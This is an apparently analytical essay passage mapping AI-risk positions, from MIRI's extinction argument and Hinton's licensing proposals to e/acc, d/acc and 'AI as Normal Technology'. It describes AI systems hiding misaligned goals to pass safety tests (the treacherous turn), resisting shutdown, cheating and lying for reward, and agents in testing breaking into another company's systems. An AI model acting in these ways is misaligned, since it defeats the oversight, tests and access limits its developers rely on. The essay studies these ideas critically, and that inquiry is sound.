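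The second step is that very different goals call for the same means. A system with a goal for next year is usually more likely to achieve it if the system still exists then and still has that goal, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off or altering it. Money, energy and computing power also help with most goals. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported Geoffrey Hinton's version, in which an AI system works out subgoals that lead it to get rid of people even though nobody meant any harm.

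Neither thesis shows that any actual system will have a dangerous goal. For that step, MIRI's *The Problem* argues from how companies make AI. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it, and many different goals could produce the same score. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. The taste was a good guide to nourishment until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to leave AI systems with similar stand-ins for what their developers wanted, which will stop matching the developers' wishes as the systems become more capable.

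A capable system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to hide that goal, since developers who noticed would retrain the system or shut it down. It would behave well until it no longer needed to. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this the *treacherous turn*, and it makes safety tests much less informative. Suppose a developer thinks a new system has a 50% chance of being treacherous. A safe system always passes the tests, and the tests catch a treacherous one 20% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is treacherous falls only to 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If the tests never catch treacherous systems, the chance stays at 50%.

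The last step in the argument is that failure may be irreversible. Engineers normally learn from their mistakes, but they couldn't learn from one that killed everyone. MIRI thinks that a hostile superintelligence would win any conflict with people. It imagines such a system as at least as capable as a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people and so get through almost 200 years of thought every week. MIRI grants that these scientists would have to wait for experiments, but it expects them to find ways to run fewer. If people can't defeat such a system, its makers have to get its goal right on the first try.

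MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Someone can find all five steps of the argument plausible and still arrive at a much lower figure. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To get above 90%, each step needs a chance of about 98%. MIRI would object that this arithmetic makes disaster seem to depend on an unlikely series of events. In its view, most goals an AI could have would be fatal to people, and an AI could take over in many ways, only one of which has to work.

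### Objections to the steps

Bostrom's best-known example is a system that turns the whole Earth, people included, into paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls such scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Harry Law's objection, in the Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, is more specific. He accepts that intelligence and goals can be separate in theory. But today's language models learn by predicting human writing, and a model can't predict what people will praise or condemn without representing human values in some way. On Law's account, developers don't have to add values from scratch, because further training can select from those the model already has.

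Law disputes the step about wrong goals, not the orthogonality thesis. MIRI replies that a system can give the right answers in an ethics test without having the values those answers express. Both claims could be true. Researchers would need a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings to settle the matter, and MIRI cites researchers in that field who say they are far from having one.

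In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) states instrumental convergence in terms of decision theory and finds some truth in it. But it isn't always possible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A harbour, for example, gives a shipping company power but is of little use to a mountaineer. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This partly supports the pessimists, since those are the agents they worry about.

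Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence claim, and that none of the leading defences, including the mathematical theorems about power-seeking, establishes that version. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap in the argument that AI will resist being switched off. Survival could be useful to a system without the system fighting people for it. More money would help almost anyone achieve their aims, yet few people rob banks, because robbery has drawbacks and most people care about other things too. A pessimist can answer that fighting people would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence, but that is an extra premise that needs its own support.

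These papers make a strong case against risk estimates above 90%, but a much weaker case that the risk is small, because a conclusion can be fairly likely even when the argument for it falls short of proof.

Pessimists can now also point to events. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), which introduces a series of his lectures, reports his view that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main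 differences, he says, were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely. The incident therefore supports the claim that systems will seek unauthorised means to an end, but offers little support for the claim that they will go on to seek control of everything.

### From licences to a worldwide ban

People who accept much of this argument ask governments for very different things. According to the Cosmos Institute's guide, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are at the milder end. They want governments to be ready to license the most advanced AI development and to order pauses when worrying abilities appear. They also want security standards for AI companies and a rule that a third of research budgets go to safety.

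In an October 2026 interview described in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton proposed that developers should have to prove a system safe before release, as drug companies do for the US Food and Drug Administration. He also said that AI development won't stop and that its benefits are too great to refuse. McCurry's *AI should be for benefit rather than 'ruination' of mankind* reports that in November he urged European leaders to work for global regulation.

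Christiano goes somewhat further and thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down much more sharply later. The activist group PauseAI wants governments to ban training runs above a certain size until researchers have solved the alignment problem. It also wants a treaty between the United States and China, and an international agency to monitor AI companies, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

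In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act without waiting for another warning. MIRI also wants a worldwide ban, with an "off switch" as a first step. Governments would identify who is developing advanced AI, track the specialised computer chips, and confine the work to a few monitored sites that they could close. Yudkowsky is open to air strikes on data centres to enforce a ban, according to the Cosmos Institute's guide. His co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, would stop the training of general-purpose systems but keep specialised ones for cancer research or safer self-driving cars. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that Soares puts the risk of extinction within ten years above 50% and doesn't save for retirement. He also says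 he doesn't think extinction is inevitable.

Hinton and MIRI differ partly over testing. Drug-style approval works only if an examiner can tell a safe system from a dangerous one before its release. If the treacherous turn is possible, a dangerous superintelligent system could be clever enough to pass the examination. Hinton may accept this for superintelligence, since he also says humanity is "toast" unless developers can make AI care about people. But he evidently thinks an approval process would be worth having in the meantime, while MIRI thinks no current test would justify going ahead.

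Stated probabilities are a poor guide to these positions. MIRI quotes Hinton as giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the risk was more than 50%. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), his estimate in December 2024 was 10–20% within 30 years, while Christiano's in September 2026 was 15% within three. Spread evenly over the years, Hinton's December 2024 figure comes to between 0.35% and 0.74% a year and Christiano's to about 5.3%, at least seven times as high, even though the totals are similar. The two also estimated different risks, Hinton that of extinction and Christiano that of a catastrophic loss of control, which people might survive.

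### Three sub-schools and an infinite loss

McCord's label covers all of these people, but his essay for the Cosmos Institute traces their outlook to rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism. Rationalists try to revise the probability of a belief as evidence comes in (Bayesian updating) and then choose the action with the best expected results. Longtermists count future people, so they consider extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Effective altruists give people the same weight however distant they are in space or time.

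Rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism fit together easily. Rationalists have a method for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, longtermists say how much is at stake, and effective altruists multiply the two to decide how much to spend. McCord thinks each school takes too narrow a view. He complains, for example, that longtermists focus so much on the extreme case that they overlook nearer threats such as propaganda, isolation and the loss of office jobs.

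His description doesn't fit the argument, though it may fit the history of the movement. None of the five steps involves future generations or the duty to give effectively. Someone who has never read a rationality blog and cares only about her own children still has good reason to worry if she finds the steps convincing.

McCord's most serious charge is that effective altruism, when applied to AI, multiplies even a tiny probability of doom by an infinitely bad outcome. The result is infinitely bad, so nothing else could then compete for attention.

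Taken literally, the equation is useless even to pessimists. If extinction has a value of minus infinity, then a 50% chance of it and a 1% chance both have an expected value of minus infinity. Unless the loss is finite, the equation gives no reason to prefer the smaller risk, so nobody could use it to recommend safety research.

The charge is more serious with finite numbers. *Bloomberg* columnist Matt Levine, as quoted in *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI*, imagined that $1 million spent on alignment researchers had a 1% chance of preventing extinction. He admitted he had made up the number and said any such number would be made up. A 1% chance of saving all 8 billion people alive would save 80 million lives on average, whereas the same money spent on mosquito nets might save a few hundred.

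Suppose the true chance is one in a billion. The gift to the researchers would then save an expected eight lives, fewer than the mosquito nets would. But a longtermist who also counts a trillion future people would add another 1,000 lives, making the gift to the researchers the better choice again. This result depends on multiplying a tiny, invented probability by an enormous, equally uncertain number of people, and McCord is right to distrust it.

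Many pessimists don't need this multiplication. Yudkowsky and Soares both put the risk above 50%, and even Amodei's range starts at 10%. A 10% risk means an expected loss of 800 million people who are already alive. A government that believed this wouldn't need to consider future generations, let alone infinitely many of them, to treat AI as an emergency. To answer these pessimists, critics have to show that these pessimists' probabilities are too high, which means going back to the steps of the argument.

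McCord's worry still partly applies to individual donors, because a high p(doom) doesn't give a donation a high chance of averting doom. Suppose $10 billion of research would lower the risk from 10% to 9%. A gift of $1,000 pays for one ten-millionth of that research, so on average it lowers the risk by one in a billion, which is as small as the probability that made the earlier gamble look foolish. But the donor, like a voter in an election, is contributing to a larger effort that has a reasonable chance of success, whereas the entire $1 million in the earlier case was a long shot.

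### Three arguments for going faster

The founders of e/acc, which began in late 2022, base their argument on physics. One of them is Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who posted as "Beff Jezos". In their founding statement, which Justen quotes, they assert that the universe has a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations, which are better at finding and using free energy, meaning energy that can do work. A forest captures sunlight that would otherwise only warm bare rock, and a civilisation with nuclear reactors can use energy that no forest can reach. The founders see AI as the next stage in this process and urge people to advance it. Verdon told *Forbes* that the aim is to increase the scale of civilisation, measured by the energy it produces and consumes.

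The main objection comes from David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality slide from what is to what ought to be. Even if the universe does tend towards greater use of energy, it doesn't follow that we should help it do so. Iron tends to rust and epidemics tend to spread, but nobody thinks we should help them. The word "utility" in the founding statement partly hides this gap, because it makes converting energy sound good by definition.

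Some supporters fill the gap by stating a value openly. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* reproduces a list of e/acc principles that gives humanity the overarching goal of preserving "the light of consciousness". Adding this premise avoids Hume's error, but the moral conclusion then depends on the premise, and physics provides only a prediction. Pessimists can accept the same premise and reach the opposite conclusion, since they think a badly made superintelligence might end consciousness.

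Two principles on the list seem to conflict. One is that nothing can stop the combined force of technology and markets, and the other, in capital letters, is that humans have agency right now. If people can't affect the process, a movement to accelerate it has little point, but if they can, their opponents may be able to slow it down. A supporter might answer that people control the timing and details but not the final outcome. That answer is consistent, but it makes the pace of change an ordinary policy dispute rather than something settled by a law of the universe.

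Andreessen's market argument doesn't rely on this physics. As McCord presents it, Andreessen follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in treating the market as a "discovery machine". Knowledge of what people need and what might work is scattered among millions of people. Prices and competition bring that knowledge together, and no official or committee could collect it all in advance. A regulator who decides beforehand which AI systems people may build will therefore block many good ideas that nobody has thought of yet. In Justen's account, accelerationists also argue that governments may use AI rules to gain power and that large companies may use talk of safety to keep out small competitors.

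This is a good argument about most products, including most AI products. It is much weaker when the people who take a risk don't bear the losses. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $1 billion by releasing a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion. The company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and the release looks profitable. Discovery by trial and error also works only if people survive the errors, and pessimists deny that they would in the case of superintelligence. In a related complaint, McCord points out that classical liberals such as Locke and Montesquieu relied on rights and constitutional government to guide progress, and didn't expect the market to run itself.

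The third argument is about the deaths that delay could cause. If AI will cure diseases, some people will die because regulators hesitated, even though no one will be able to identify them. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in twenty, each year of delay would result in 3 million preventable deaths. People tend to overlook such deaths, and pessimists who count only the lives a pause might save are miscalculating its effects.

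Accelerationists do the same when they count only the deaths that a pause would cause. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a year's delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 3 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.04 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Anyone who shares Christiano's estimate, or even Hinton's, should think that a well-spent year could easily reduce the risk by that much.

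People might not use the year well. One e/acc principle is that trying to stall progress is itself risky, and a pause might stop only careful developers while careless ones continue. In that case, the delay could lead to 3 million deaths and also make extinction more likely. Agreeing on how great AI's benefits will be wouldn't settle this dispute, because the two sides would still have to agree on what would happen during a pause.

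### A tool or a successor

Accelerationists disagree about who should benefit from AI. McCord describes one group that regards AI as a powerful tool for meeting human needs. Andreessen calls it a "Philosopher's Stone", the substance that alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. He expects it to relieve stagnation, provide unlimited energy and perhaps overcome death. Others regard AI as humanity's successor. Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence, and that consciousness must move into non-biological material to reach the stars.

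The two groups oppose the same regulations today, so their disagreement seldom matters in politics. It would matter a great deal if AI systems began to run the economy for their own purposes and the human population dwindled. Someone who sees AI as a tool would consider this about the worst possible failure, while someone who sees it as a successor could consider it a success if the machines were conscious and flourishing.

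McCord argues that if AI is only a tool, people still have to decide what to do with it, and the old questions about the good life return. If it embodies the direction of nature, people have no control over where it goes and their moral opinions hardly matter. He thinks that Andreessen leans towards the first view but sometimes borrows the language of the second, as in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*'s reference to a technological "superman". The manifesto also lists Beff Jezos among its patron saints, which makes the difference between the two views easy to miss.

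People outside accelerationism also take sides on whether AI should replace humans or leave them in charge. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, leads the development of very powerful systems and warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of them. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he rejected any "handover" of society to AI and wanted technology that gives everyone more agency. Hinton's hopes fit neither position. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) reports his suggestion that a superior AI might care for people as a mother cares for her child, in which case people would no longer be in charge but would not have been replaced.

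### A forecast and a policy

Optimism is a forecast that AI will do more good than harm, while accelerationism is a policy of developing it as fast as possible with few restraints. The two often go together, and McCord treats them almost as one school, but a person can hold either without the other. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen oppose writing detailed rules in advance, but they accept that AI carries real risks. According to the Cosmos Institute's guide, their reason is that nobody can predict the next few years well enough to write good rules. Someone could favor a fairly permissive policy for this reason without being optimistic about AI.

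Heads of AI companies also differ about speed. The same guide describes Altman and Amodei as expecting abundance, with enough redistribution to keep people out of poverty even if wages collapse. Yet Arab News' *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* reported that both called in 2026 for AI development to slow down, but that the French company Mistral disagreed and urged Europe to press on. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told European leaders in November that they now needed speed, money and close coordination, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

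The table below separates the forecast from the policy. Mensch's forecast is inferred from his advice, and the other placements are based on views described above or in the previous section.

| | Wants to go faster | Wants to go slower |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects a mostly good outcome** | Mensch, who told European leaders that they needed speed, as Boursorama reported | Altman and Amodei, whose calls for a slowdown Arab News reported |
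| **Expects grave danger** | Aschenbrenner, who fits the dominance doctrine of Amadori and colleagues and wants democracies to win the race | Soares, who would halt the training of general-purpose AI, as IBTimes UK reported |

A single scale from pessimism to optimism fits Mensch and Soares, but it has no natural place for people who expect good outcomes and want to slow AI development, or for people who see great danger and want to speed it up.

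Two mapmakers who agree about everything Amodei believes could still put him in different rows, depending on how much weight they give a catastrophe. The top of his range is a 25% chance of catastrophe. If the outcome is otherwise good, and a good outcome counts as +1 and a catastrophe as −1, his average is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and he belongs in the upper row. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a good outcome is good, the average is 0.75 − 2.5 = −1.75. Even at 10%, the bottom of his range, it would be slightly below zero.

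How optimistic or pessimistic people are about AI also depends on how fast they assume it will be developed. MIRI assumes that governments don't intervene when it puts the risk above 90%, and Christiano assumes that companies build AI as fast as they can when he gives roughly even odds. Both would give a lower figure for a world that took their advice. An accelerationist might become more pessimistic if governments imposed a worldwide ban. A survey that asks people what they expect from AI without specifying the speed of development will mix their opinions about the technology with their guesses about politics.

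Surprisingly, some people who see grave danger in AI also want to develop it faster. Those who hold the dominance doctrine fear that a hostile state will get superintelligence first, so they want to get there before it does. Justen describes a milder version of this view among some of Anthropic's supporters, who fear a catastrophe but think that only a company at the frontier can do the necessary safety research, push its rivals towards better standards and warn governments in time.

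Wanting to be first is slightly different from wanting everyone to go fast. A government or a safety-minded company would lose its main reason to hurry if it could verify that all its rivals had stopped. Andreessen and Verdon would still want to hurry, because they want AI's benefits, or its successors, as soon as possible, whoever builds them. The two groups therefore differ on whether they would accept a worldwide pause if they could be sure that nobody was cheating.

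## Third-way positions and critics of present harms

Many people want neither the pessimists' worldwide ban nor the accelerationists' race, and dividing the debate into two camps puts all of them in the middle. Some hold a view with its own premises, which would make sense to someone who had never heard of Yudkowsky or Andreessen. Others only object that one side worries too much and the other too little. A rough way to tell the two groups apart is to cross out every sentence that criticises an extreme and see whether a position remains.

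### McCord's enterprising optimism

McCord presents his third way as a mean between two extremes and calls it "balanced, enterprising optimism". One of its premises, which also underlies the horizontal axis of his map, is that people must ask which goals are worth having. He credits science and classical liberalism with modern abundance and expects AI to add to it, but he doesn't treat progress as an end in itself.

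The other premise is that individuals should judge for themselves. McCord borrows here from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, who thought that when citizens stop deferring to an aristocracy, they start deferring to impersonal forces. An AI adviser that seems neutral could become such a force. A woman might ask an AI assistant which job to take, how to vote and whether to marry, and get excellent advice every time. She would be better off by most measures of welfare, but McCord would still see a loss, because the woman no longer exercises her own judgement. Neither the pessimists' five steps nor the accelerationists' arguments cover her case.

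In policy, McCord distrusts order that someone designs from above, for which he uses the Greek word *taxis*, and prefers order that grows from below, or *kosmos*. So he favours decentralised, gradual reform and warns against a world state, even one meant to reduce risk. He therefore disagrees with pessimists who want central control, and he also objects to any morality that adds up all values on a single scale. Against the accelerationists, he denies that growth is the only aim of human life.

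McCord's position gives little guidance in a hard case, such as a company whose own researchers see a 5% chance of losing control of its next system. In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, he recommends weighing such concerns carefully against drastic countermeasures, but he gives no threshold and doesn't say who should do the weighing. Both supporters and opponents of stopping the company could quote him. His most concrete proposals concern education, such as a fellowship that gives entrepreneurs time to study philosophy. He has a distinctive view of what AI is for, but his views on regulation are hard to distinguish from those of Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen, who is a founding fellow of McCord's institute.

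### Waiting for harms and learning from them

Ball and Cowen start from their own premise, a distrust of forecasts, which leads them to oppose setting detailed rules in advance. According to the Cosmos Institute's guide, they also regard detailed doom scenarios as arrogant and worry that a mistaken rule will be hard to repeal. They want society to learn what AI does by using it, and to respond through existing institutions. The guide lists tort law (which lets injured people sue), standards bodies, experiments by individual American states, and disclosure requirements.

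Safety rules for AI can develop without anyone predicting the problem. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and a patient sues. The company pays, its insurer demands changes, and a standards body writes a test for medical chatbots. One state makes the test compulsory, and other states copy the law if it works.

This policy differs from acceleration, even if both camps oppose the same bill. Justen reports that in 2025 the Tech Right tried to punish states for regulating AI, which would have removed one of the institutions on the guide's list. Ball and Cowen also reject the pessimists' demand for rules before harm occurs.

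The method works only if people survive the harms, can trace them to their source and see them often enough to learn from them. An AI takeover would meet none of these conditions. The argument from ignorance can also be used against the method, because if nobody can predict AI, nobody can predict that its first serious accident will be small. Ball and Cowen could reply that bad regulation is a familiar harm, while catastrophe is speculative. That may be right, but it is a judgement about the odds, and a pessimist can still dispute it while accepting everything they say about the limits of prediction.

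### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants defensive technologies to be developed first. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed *d/acc*, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He observes that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that people can choose which to speed up. His examples of defence include vaccines, air filtration and secure software. He also makes the political argument that where defence is easy, small communities can resist bullies without a powerful protector, and cites mountainous Switzerland as an example.

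The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Suppose 100 groups a year could each try to start an epidemic, with a 1% chance of success, so that one succeeds in an average year. A licensing system that stops 90 of them cuts this to one success a decade. Filters and vaccines that lower each group's chance to 0.1% have the same effect, and nobody has to find the groups. Buterin therefore rejects the pessimists' reliance on central control, which creates a powerful controller who may also be dangerous. He also rejects e/acc's view that all progress deserves the same push, since markets may pay little to prevent epidemics.

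The usual objection is that many defensive technologies can also be used to attack. Suppose a program can find 90 of the 100 flaws in a piece of software. If the maker runs it before release and fixes all 90, an attacker with the same program finds nothing. If the maker runs it only after release, an attacker with the program can exploit those 90 flaws until users install the repairs. The same program helps the defender in one case and the attacker in the other, so calling it defensive says little about whom it will help, and someone still has to decide who gets it first. The objection doesn't apply to air filters, which are of little use in an attack, but the problem gets worse the more general a technology is, and AI is among the most general.

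Buterin doesn't claim that better defences are enough for superintelligence. In a January 2025 follow-up, he discussed legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, a worldwide "soft pause" that would cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. D/acc has its own premises, but its author's fallback on how fast to build the most powerful AI is a pessimist's policy.

### AI as normal technology

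*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity. They offer the comparison as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They expect AI to have very large effects, but over decades. They reject the view, shared by doomers and utopians, that AI is something like a separate species, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

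*AI as Normal Technology* mainly argues that several slow steps separate a new ability from its effect on society. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate the steps with software. Researchers invent a language model, a company turns it into a code editor, individuals learn to make simple apps with it, and eventually people change how they use software. Each step has its own speed limit. If a new drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, an AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from ten years to seven. It couldn't cut more until someone changed how drug trials work.

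Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first one was released, and that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This supports their claim that products matter as well as abilities. But it also means that one software update changed what looked like a slow human habit. A survey of American doctors fits the thesis better. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A software update can't change hospitals' liability rules and professional codes. However, figures from 2024 are weak evidence of how doctors use AI now.

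The argument about safety is separate. In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasted resilience, which spreads defences across society, with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most hands and so depends on a single chokepoint. A chokepoint that stops 90% of attacks lets 10% through, while three independent defences that each stop 60% let through 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. But if any attack that beats one defence beats them all, 40% get through. The case for resilience therefore depends on defences that fail for different reasons, and a superintelligent attacker might find a way around all of them. Buterin's position has the same strength and weakness.

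The institute's article admits that many readers accept the argument about the economy but not the one about safety. The newsletter considers this combination coherent but warns that mixing the normal-technology view with its main rival risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The two statements are compatible, but together they mean that the "worldview" is less unified than the name suggests.

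The main rival is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same month in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The team behind it replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six theses, including that AI will diffuse slowly and that control is adequate without alignment. One dispute is about forecasting, where Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has little room to beat trained teams of people. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If an election candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, and a decent one who says 60% scores 0.22. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to make human brains perfect at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant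 teams with computers and good data, not unaided brains. They could still be wrong if an AI found better data than the teams did, because the best possible score would then improve.

Their position has moved since 2025. That September they thought the field was nowhere near *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and they conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. Narayanan (2026) gave the condition more prominence in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL, whose first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.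 They report that expert reviewers rejected papers written by AI agents, but Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, describe this as early evidence from only two case studies. The change makes their view easier to test, because they now name the event that would count most against it.

### Eleven points of agreement

Narayanan and Kapoor have also written an article with their rivals. At a workshop in July 2025, participants from both sides spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, lists eleven points that Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors accept.

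They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that match the best people at virtually everything people do, but work faster and more cheaply. They expect AI to match experts on most existing tests within a few years, yet none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They all consider AI at least as important as the internet, and they agree that alignment is unsolved. The policies they support include independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They would keep today's AI systems from controlling nuclear weapons or data centres, and would have governments watch for any secret attempt at rapid AI self-improvement.

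Some of these points are easy to agree on. For example, if strong AGI is defined as a system that outdoes people at nearly everything, it is easy to accept that its arrival within a decade wouldn't be normal. The list also leaves out the policies that divide people most, such as a pause or a treaty, and the five signatories can't speak for MIRI or Andreessen.

Large disagreements remain. In November 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors also expect every method of control except alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The two groups therefore make similar forecasts for the period before strong AGI and very different ones for what follows. Ranking all five by how much change they expect by 2028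 would place them close together, while ranking the same views by the change expected by 2040 would put the two groups at opposite ends.

### The advantage of standing in the middle

Calling a view the mean between extremes makes it sound wise even without an argument for it. The habit goes back to Aristotle, who placed courage between cowardice and recklessness but added that some things, such as theft and murder, are wrong in any amount.

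The middle also depends on which extremes a writer chooses. PauseAI could call itself the moderate choice between Hinton's proposal for licences and Yudkowsky's for air strikes. Narayanan and Kapoor have suggested in their newsletter that their view may already be the middle ground between belief in imminent superintelligence and doubt about AI, since they expect larger effects on work than many economists do. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2060 is in the middle if two others say 2030 and 2100, but is the sceptic if the only other person says 2030.

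In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues proposed sorting views about AI on a square instead of a line. One axis measures how seriously people take AI's potential, and the other measures how seriously they take the obstacles between its abilities and its effects. Company chiefs who promise rapid transformation share a corner with critics who want to slow AI down, because both groups think the technology will overcome the obstacles. People who defend existing professions and rules against AI are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the corner that takes both things seriously. The square shows that opponents can share a premise, which a line could not show. But its axes favor that last corner, because few people would admit to taking an important matter lightly. If the axes instead measured how much change people expect from AI by 2040 and how many years they expect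 institutions to delay it, no corner would look better by definition.

The word "normal" is similarly appealing. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, compares it with slogans such as "Code is Law" and predicts that people will misread it in constructive ways. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan explained that "normal" included changes as large as electricity, and his interviewer, the political scientist Yascha Mounk, replied that this still sounded fairly abnormal. The newsletter concedes that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title, but would not have signalled the contrast with the superintelligence view.

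None of this counts against the positions themselves, because the best policy sometimes does lie in between. Suppose each year of delay means 3 million preventable deaths, the figure used earlier, and the risk of extinction starts at 10% and halves with each year of careful work. With 8 billion people alive, no delay means an expected loss of 800 million lives. Eight years of delay means 24 million deaths, plus about 3 million expected from the remaining risk. Twenty years means 60 million, almost all from the delay itself. On these assumptions, a moderate pause is better than either a race or a permanent ban. But if the risk starts at 0.01%, or if delay does nothing to reduce it, it is best not to pause. A supporter of a third way can therefore defend it by defending the estimates behind it.

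### Critics who reject the question

Placing views on a line from pessimism to optimism sorts them by how people expect AI to turn out for humanity. Researchers and activists who put present harms first object that this treats humanity as if everyone shared one fate. Suppose a face-recognition system misidentifies 1% of 900 people in one group and 30% of 100 people in another. It is right about 96% of the time overall. An optimist could cite that average, but the 30 people misidentified in the smaller group may care more about who approved the system and whether they can appeal than about the average.

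Justen traces this school to the mid-2010s and to work on racial bias in face recognition and in software that advises on prison sentences. Its members later took up the treatment of workers who label data for AI systems, and the industry's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, calls AGI a mythology in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, because companies can invoke it to override almost any other public aim. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe how DAIR, Gebru's institute, wants communities affected by a technology to help design it and to share authorship and resources.

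The school developed these premises and policies independently of the two poles. The critics reject both the pessimists' focus on a speculative future and the accelerationists' assumption that growth will benefit everyone. A position halfway between those views would be a moderate forecast about superintelligence, a subject the critics consider a distraction. The critics do not fit the square either. They share some policies with defenders of existing institutions, but DAIR hardly wants to preserve a social order it regards as unjust.

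Watters (2026), a writer on education technology, extends the criticism to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. She thinks that calling AI normal replaces the story of doom with a story of inevitable progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that scientists and engineers are not neutral agents of progress, because they depend on the companies and government agencies that pay them. She wants to discuss AI in terms of power. The charge of inevitability seems unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject technological determinism, and Watters allows that her reading may be ungenerous. Her point about power is harder to dismiss. Slow diffusion gives people time to shape a technology, but a school board that has signed a contract may leave its teachers and pupils no say in it, however long the change takes.

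Watters also claims that AI still doesn't work as advertised. Her argument about power doesn't depend on this, and might be stronger without it, because an employer gains more control from a surveillance system that works than from one that fails.

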